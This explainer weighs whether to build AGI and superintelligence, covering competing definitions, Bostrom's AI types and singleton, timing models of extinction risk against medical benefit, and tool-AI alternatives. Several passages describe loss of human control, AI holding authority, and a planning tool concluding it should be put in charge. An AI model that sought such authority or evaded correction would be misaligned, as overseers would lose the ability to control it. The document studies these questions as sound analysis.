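# Should we build all-powerful general AI? The arguments and the public debate

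## What "all-powerful general AI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions differ on the details. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, say they intend to build one or both. Researchers, company heads, politicians and campaigners now publicly disagree about whether the labs should do so and who is entitled to decide.

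The ambition to build general AI predates the companies now pursuing it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known for its "Levels of AGI" scheme, traces the ambition to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that started AI as a field, and the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud's 1997 article on military technology.

"All-powerful general AI" has no technical definition. The phrase combines four properties that can vary independently: generality, capability, autonomy and authority.

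### Generality, capability, autonomy and authority

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and capability is how well it does them. General-purpose AI can be used for many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not plan for. A specialised tool is an AI system for one bounded task, such as forecasting storms or predicting protein shapes. Some critics of AGI would rather have many specialised tools than one general system.

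Autonomy is how long an AI system acts without supervision. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. The longer an agent works alone, the more its alignment matters, meaning whether it reliably does what its makers or users intend, or what is right. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes.

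A system has authority over a decision if its output settles the matter and no person has to approve it. Engineers build the other three properties into a system, but people normally grant it authority by law, by contract or simply by no longer checking its output.

| System | Generality | Capability | Autonomy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-forecasting model | One task | Can exceed human forecasters | Runs on a schedule, takes no further action | None; officials issue the warnings |
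| Chatbot | Very wide | Expert on some questions, poor on others | Stops after each answer | None, though users may defer to it |
| Coding agent | Wide within software work | Often at a professional's level | Hours between instructions | Whatever its user permits, such as changing files |
| AI that governs (hypothetical) | Wide | Unknown; holding the post does not guarantee it | Indefinite | Budgets, policing, perhaps war |

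The governing AI need not be the most capable system in the table. A crude scoring program already has more authority than the best chatbot if a welfare office lets it reject claims. A superintelligence that only gave advice would hold no formal authority, although this would matter less if ministers always did what it advised. The 2026 dispute over handover, meaning that people deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over major social decisions, is about this fourth property. Much of the worry about concentration of power, where a small group gains the ability to decide for everyone else without effective checks, is also about this property. AI could bring about such a concentration whether or not it was obedient.

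Morris and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. They list six levels of autonomy, from work that people do without AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not oblige anyone to use them. In their example, people will still have reasons to switch off the automation once fully self-driving cars are widely available, such as teaching a learner or holding a driving test. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

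*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it can take in, and its ability to cope with material absent from its training. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Researchers also disagree about whether generality has degrees. Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose levels because they objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no matter. The coding agent in the table, for example, is hard to classify as narrow or general because it can do more than one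 task but not every task.

### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is practical because people already put prices on work. But Morris and colleagues point out that some activities that require intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is capable of, so it would never produce the economic value. Money alone is also a poor measure of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counters that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

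Whether any system meets the charter's definition today depends on what counts as work. If cooking, nursing and building count, no system meets it. If only work at a computer counts, the answer depends on how one averages over thousands of occupations, and the definition includes no method for that.

The "Levels of AGI" scheme uses several levels instead of a single threshold. A system at Level 1 ("Emerging") equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Level 2 ("Competent") requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, Level 3 ("Expert") the 90th, and Level 4 ("Exceptional", formerly "Virtuoso") the 99th. A system at Level 5 ("Superhuman") outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, ranks as superhuman but narrow. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on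 most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1. The best models of December 2026 pass the Level 2 bar in much of mathematics, programming and writing, often by a wide margin. There is a reasonable case for calling them "Competent AGI", but it is not conclusive because the scheme has no agreed set of tasks. Its creators expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, but declined to name a figure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the scheme with stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It also notes that the choice of tests and any future revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, which is itself competing to build AGI.

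Hendrycks and colleagues took their measure from the testing of people. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The map gives ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

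- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems, and working memory
- storing new long-term memories, and retrieving old ones accurately
- visual processing, auditory processing, and speed

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Developers work around that gap by feeding a model very long inputs, such as a whole body of code, each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that gives a brittle illusion of generality and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

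Newer models would very probably score above 57%. Whether one would reach 100% depends largely on memory and on the weighting. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weighting is one of many reasonable choices. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another map of human cognition for the same purpose and argues that existing tests in general miss part of what people can do and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

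Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, uses a much more demanding definition. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay against building AGI, describes AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so a system with only two of the three falls short. The chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?" reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. Aguirre acknowledges that no human can do this, and suggests imagining the ten most competent people one knows of combined into one. Below full AGI he places "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. In 2025 he thought OpenAI's o3 model might qualify as expert-competitive in mathematics, programming and some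 hard sciences. Current models fit that description better than o3 did, but none is full AGI.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Autonomy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People doing most economically valuable work | Required | Not met if physical work counts; disputable otherwise |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults, by percentile | Graded separately | Above "Emerging"; a fair case for "Competent" |
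| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Not included | Not met by GPT-5 in 2025; memory is the main obstacle |
| Keep the Future Human | Top experts in all fields | Required | Not met |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree on whether AGI exists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the familiar term creates an "illusion of consensus" that hides conflicts over what AI research is for. They conclude that researchers should drop AGI as the field's guiding goal and name specific goals instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

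Definitions of superintelligence agree more closely, but they differ on how capable the system must be. Morris and colleagues define it as a general system that outperforms every individual human. Aguirre's definition requires it to outperform humanity's collective expertise, which is a much higher bar because large institutions can already do things that none of their members could do alone. Neither definition requires the system to have any authority, so one that only answered questions in a laboratory could in principle qualify.

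Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid. They also describe AI that carries out all AI research without human input. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

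### Bostrom's types and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of this debate's vocabulary, distinguished types of advanced AI by what they do with their intelligence. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, describes three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be very long-term.

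A chatbot resembles a weak oracle, and a coding agent resembles a weak genie. The name "sovereign" is misleading because it suggests a ruler. Bostrom uses it for high autonomy, with or without authority. According to the summary, an AI that worked in an office and made its own decisions there would be a sovereign in this sense, and so would any human employee.

Bostrom's fourth type is the tool, a system whose designers do not intend it to pursue goals. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2012 case for tools, which uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would best achieve some result. The tool then shows the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If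 programmers can separate these steps, they can choose the safer option of having the system show its calculation.

Bostrom doubted that the separation would hold for very powerful systems. Finding a good plan for a hard problem takes a wide and powerful search, which may turn up a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. A person who follows that plan causes the same harm the agent would have. The types also overlap, since an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for what a genie would have done. The ranking of oracles as safest and sovereigns as most dangerous is less certain than it seems, because an obedient oracle or genie gives great power to whoever operates it.

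Taken literally, "all-powerful" corresponds to another of Bostrom's ideas, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart. It need not be a single mind, and it might only enforce a few background rules. A singleton could therefore exist without any AI, and a superintelligent AI would not be a singleton if other superintelligences kept it in check.

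### Present systems and the labs' stated goals

The best public models of December 2026 write and test software, prove theorems that mathematicians had left open, and work as agents on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on tasks that call for judgement. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind. No government has put an AI in charge of a country, and these systems get their authority mostly from the permission of individual users and firms.

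OpenAI is explicit about going further. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They look ahead to superintelligence and want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles Altman published that April focus less on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did, and more on present questions of power. Those principles, OpenAI's *Our principles*, still refer to "other AGI efforts", and the company expects that it will sometimes have to cooperate with them before proceeding.

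Other companies have put "superintelligence" in their names. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has the declared purpose of building it, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, says that "many leading AI companies" aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but doesn't name them. Some labs have preferred other terms. In 2023, the mission statement of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used "transformative AI", and Google DeepMind's researchers mostly use "AGI".

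### Three separate questions

Once the four properties are apart, the dispute divides into three questions:

1. Should anyone build AI that is both highly general and more capable than people?
2. If such systems exist, how freely should they act?
3. Should they ever hold authority over decisions that bind other people?

A person can consistently answer yes to one of these three questions and no to another. They might want a superintelligent oracle but oppose a superintelligent sovereign, or accept agents that work alone for weeks but still want elected people to decide every law and budget. A no can also be provisional. Aguirre opposes building full AGI now, but accepts that humanity might one day choose to make more sovereign systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Democratic input, meaning any procedure that gives the public a say in whether or how AI is built,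 can bear on all three questions.

OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute both say that people should keep control of the future. They disagree about whether building superintelligence is compatible with that.

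## The case for building: benefits and the cost of delay

Proponents of superintelligence usually start from its benefits. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would bring very large benefits, above all in medicine.
2. Delay forfeits those benefits, and people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. The risks are smaller than the gain, or developers can reduce them on the way.
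4. Therefore developers should build it, and soon.

The claim about delay is needed because a person could agree that superintelligence would be very good and still be willing to wait a century for it. The claim about risk is the most disputed. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so some philosophers and economists have instead calculated how much risk would be worth accepting.

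### The promised benefits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He predicts that it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also hopes for cures for mental illness and fast economic growth in poor countries, but is less confident that AI would favour peace and democracy.

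Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that they would come faster with more talent. He accepts that research needs more than intelligence. Experiments on living things take time, useful data may not exist, and laws and habits slow the adoption of new treatments, so he forecasts years of work rather than an immediate cure for everything.

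Sam Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* is broader and less detailed. It promises "massive prosperity" and mentions fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics, as quoted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University that doubts such claims. The investor Marc Andreessen argued against delay in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

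All three men stand to gain from AI, and their texts are forecasts. Amodei's is the easiest to check because he names the steps and the obstacles. Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. If superintelligence might kill people, building it too quickly could also cause deaths, and any comparison has to count both.

### The cost of a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that superintelligence would immediately end all these deaths, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people alive now count. Delaying superintelligence by a year then means 60 million more deaths. If developers use the year to make a catastrophe less likely, each percentage point they take off the risk saves 82 million lives on average. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7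 percentage points.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It is 0.73 points multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds, or about 0.59 points if the risk starts at 20%.

Whether a year of safety work justifies the delay depends on how dangerous the system is to begin with. If the work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a one-year delay lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points, which is easily enough to justify waiting, but lowers a 2% risk by only 0.2 points, which is not enough.

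The threshold also falls if the medical benefit is uncertain. If superintelligence has an even chance of ending these deaths, a year's delay leads to 30 million additional deaths on average, and the threshold halves. It also halves if the cures work but reach only half of the people who need them.

Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk much further. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing. If 100 billion future people count equally with those alive now, each percentage point of risk means an expected loss of more than a billion lives. Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people this way. A person-affecting view considers only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on the choice.

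| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths; only existing people count | 0.73 points |
| The same, with a 20% risk at the start | 0.59 points |
| Even chance that the medicine works | 0.37 points |
| One-in-ten chance that the medicine works | 0.07 points |
| Medicine certain to work; 100 billion future people count equally | 0.06 points |

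### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the same trade-off in more detail. He adopts a person-affecting view in this paper and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He compares superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill the patient, who will soon die of the disease without it. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, since people who refuse superintelligence will still die of age and illness.

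Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

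Doubt about whether the medicine will work matters less when counting years of life instead of deaths, because a catastrophe would also destroy the chance of those extra centuries. If the medicine has a one-in-ten chance of working, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile when counting years of life, compared with 0.07 points when every death counts the same.

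Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. In his basic model the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Under this formula, people should wait as long as the falling risk saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away.

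He next adds a 3% yearly discount on future years of life, then the assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good, then diminishing returns to extra years. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Model | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
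| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With a better life afterwards | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| With diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Long delays come out best mainly when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. The delays also don't make a launch safe. In the last row, people who start from a 50% risk and wait 8.4 years launch with a risk of about 21%.

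The death rate before launch has a large effect on these figures. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, or one divided by 40. The actual rate is 0.73%, because most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Spreading their deaths evenly over time makes the next few years look more than three times as deadly as they will be. With 0.73% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to nearly 12 years. That delay is somewhat too long, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the best delay is still years rather than months.

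A more elaborate version divides the wait into the time before AGI exists, when safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and the time after, when they can test AGI itself. Bostrom assumes that access to the real system makes their work very productive for a few months and fairly productive for another year. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more than an earlier one. If AGI were available now with a 20% risk, the best pause in his main scenario would be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to develop it as fast as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

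This advice assumes that there will be a burst of safety progress and that someone will be able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that a developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and that any lead is now a matter of months. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret or military projects. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

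The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society is earlier too.

### Objections to the timing model

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gave more detailed criticism in the paper's online discussion. He objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He did not address the wish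 for the world to survive, leaving it for possible future work on the impersonal view.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care much more about present citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

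Another commenter rebuilt the basic model to see how much its results depend on that indifference. The commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this moved the optimal launch from 8 months away to 11 years away. People would still expect 1,008 more years of life, compared with 1,120 under Bostrom's assumptions. None of the cases in Bostrom's basic table still favoured an immediate launch. His short delays therefore depend on people giving future generations almost no weight, a view few people hold.

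Two more of the model's assumptions favour an early launch. It treats death as the worst outcome, although several commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. It also includes no estimate of the chance that people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in anti-aging medicine would justify a longer wait, but people disagree about whether narrower AI could deliver that progress. Another limit of the comparison with surgery is that a heart patient consents to the operation.

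### Growth against extinction

The gains Bostrom considers are mostly extra years of life. The economist Charles Jones also considered how much risk prosperity alone would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs. In his model, society should keep running it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. That number rises as people get richer, because extra money benefits them less and they have more to lose.

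How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists write this as γ (gamma):

- **γ = 1:** Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is about one in three, and by this measure the gamble is worth it.
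- **γ = 2:** Wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. The value of a year of life is already higher than that, so society should not run the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

In a second model, Jones puts all the risk at the moment of launch. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

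| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, extra consumption can add only so much to well-being, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are the same kind of good as survival, and that limit doesn't apply to them. Jones doubts that γ is 1 or lower, since any risk short of certain extinction would then be acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. If he is right, the case for taking a large risk depends on medical advances that lengthen lives, and Altman's "massive prosperity" adds little to it.

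Bostrom assumes much milder diminishing returns. He applies a γ of 0.26 to years of life, so a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much.

Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did not lengthen lives, but rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if it did. The second figure rose because a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, which makes the future far more valuable. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justified a risk of up to 50%.

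These figures compare launching with never launching. If people could launch later at a lower risk, most future generations would get the longer lives either way, and much of the reason for accepting such a risk would disappear. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option to pause. After Houlden corrected an error in 2025, pausing came out best in some cases.

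Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

The same way of valuing lives supports heavy spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) reaches a similar conclusion about government spending to prevent catastrophes in general. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has good reason both to want the benefits soon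 and to pay for safety.

### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom adds that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other threats, for example by helping states avoid war or by countering new biological weapons. This argument relies on the distinction between what his 2014 book calls "state risk" and "step risk". Nuclear war and pandemics are state risks, because every year brings some chance of disaster and the chances add up. Launching a superintelligence is a step risk, which is faced only once, at least if the danger passes once the launch has succeeded.

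A one-off risk can be worth taking if it ends a continuing one. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which adds up to about 5% over 50 years. Launching a general AI that had a 5% chance of causing extinction, but otherwise ended those dangers, would break even after about 50 years. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would break even after about five.

This also limits how far counting future generations can lower the threshold for delay. On an impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect the total, but a year's delay still exposes humanity to another year of other dangers. If the yearly risk from those dangers is 0.1% and superintelligence would end it, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the launch risk by about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people are counted. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment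 risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The same model implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The argument works only if the other dangers could end humanity. One commenter on Bostrom's paper put the chance of nuclear annihilation at perhaps 1% a year, but expected civilisation to recover within a thousand years. Such a war would be terrible for people alive today, but on an impersonal view it would matter much less than extinction.

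AI development also creates some of the continuing risk. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or drone swarms. He treats this as a reason to get through that stage quickly, but it could equally be a reason not to enter it.

### Whether more intelligence is a benefit

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* disputes an assumption behind all these calculations, that a more intelligent system would solve these problems. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their own lives, and a superintelligence might excel at things that do not help with human problems. A system that excelled at everything might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late.

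The chapter's best example is climate change, which is hard to solve partly because so many people would have to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, arrives in time and is morally acceptable to everyone. The chapter therefore argues against accepting more emissions now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the climate later. It cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who wants to commit fully to data centres because he expects the world to miss its climate goals anyway.

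This objection is weaker against the medical case. People die of Alzheimer's disease mainly because nobody knows how to cure it, not because of a lack of cooperation. Testing a cure and supplying it worldwide would still take years, which is why Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly. The chapter also says there is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible. That claim is less convincing now, because it relied on the failings of models up to 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

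*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions the value of general intelligence on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and have broad diets, and the studies Klotz reviews do not list intelligence among the causes of survival. Larger brains seem to help individual birds stay alive, but mammal species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly.

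Klotz then argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it. In the last century, humans have developed nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. Klotz thinks this follows from general intelligence itself, since the ability to solve any kind of problem includes the ability to make weapons. Even a well-aligned AGI would have it too. Klotz wants the people who build AGI to have to prove that the risks are manageable, but does not call for a ban.

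The evolutionary comparison is weaker than it first appears because it sets one species against whole groups of related species, and mammals as a group have lasted for about 200 million years. No generally intelligent species existed during the great extinctions, so we cannot tell from them how one would have fared. Klotz concedes that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent such an event, for example by deflecting an asteroid. The comparison also concerns survival over millions of years, whereas Amodei promises longer and healthier lives. Klotz acknowledges that humans have already extended their lives from roughly 30 years to over 70.

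The argument about self-made dangers is stronger, because it relies only on the record of the last century. It also affects the results of Bostrom's model, which assumes that AI poses no further danger after a successful launch. If an aligned superintelligence kept producing new dangers that carried a 1% chance of extinction each year, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The highest launch risk worth accepting in his simplest calculation would then fall from 97% to 57%.

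## Whether the benefits require general systems

The calculations in favour of launching a superintelligence compare it with a world that has no comparable medicine. If specialised tools could supply much of the benefit, the highest acceptable risk would fall. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable because people would live 1,400 more years with superintelligence and only 40 without it. If specialised tools could safely raise that 40 to 700, the limit would be 50%. If they could raise it to 1,260, the limit would be 10%. The limit equals the share of the 1,400 years that only superintelligence could supply.

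Since 2012, several researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits with less danger. People often call all these proposals "tool AI", but they leave out different things, and most keep some form of generality.

| Proposal | What it leaves out | How general it is |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI (2012) | The step from choosing an action to carrying it out | Can be fully general |
| Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) | A single agent with broad, lasting goals | General as a whole, but each service has a bounded task |
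| Bengio's Scientist AI (2025) | Goals, and any training on the effects of its answers | Can answer questions on any subject |
| Aguirre's alternative to AGI (2025) | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Can be general if it is limited in another respect |

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky made his case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent "Friendly" goals, or goals in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky argued that such an agent would be extremely dangerous even if the work seemed to succeed. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because the world's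 safety would depend on a complex theory that nobody had tested.

A tool AI only recommends actions, which people then carry out, so they can find its mistakes one at a time. Karnofsky thought that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent, and that researchers could use it to test goals before giving them to any agent.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code and becomes an agent in the process. He replied that engineers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. Others feared that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. In his design, the tool works from a fixed set of data and openly recommends collecting more if that would help. The third objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably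 ignore safety theory too, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an online forum, gives a reason why people might choose to turn tools into agents. A planning tool looks for the best way to use its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to put the tool in charge. The owner can refuse, but this is harder if competitors have put their own tools in charge.

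### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the single superintelligent agent with a large collection of AI services. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. One service interprets the request and asks the doctors questions about it. Others suggest designs, build a predictor and test it, and another monitors it on the wards. The hospital gets a stable predictor that cannot redesign itself.

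The collection includes services that develop new services, so it can eventually cover every kind of task. Drexler says the "C" in Comprehensive AI Services is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He also expects recursive self-improvement without a self-improving agent. If AI can speed up all human tasks, it can speed up AI research. The improvement then happens across many tools and research teams, so no single program has to rewrite itself.

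Drexler uses translation to show that a system can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still keep to its task. Translating very well requires some knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but the task ends when the system returns the translated text. Developers who train the system for quality and efficiency favour versions that use no computing power for anything else. AI services can also check one another's work if developers make them different enough to be independent.

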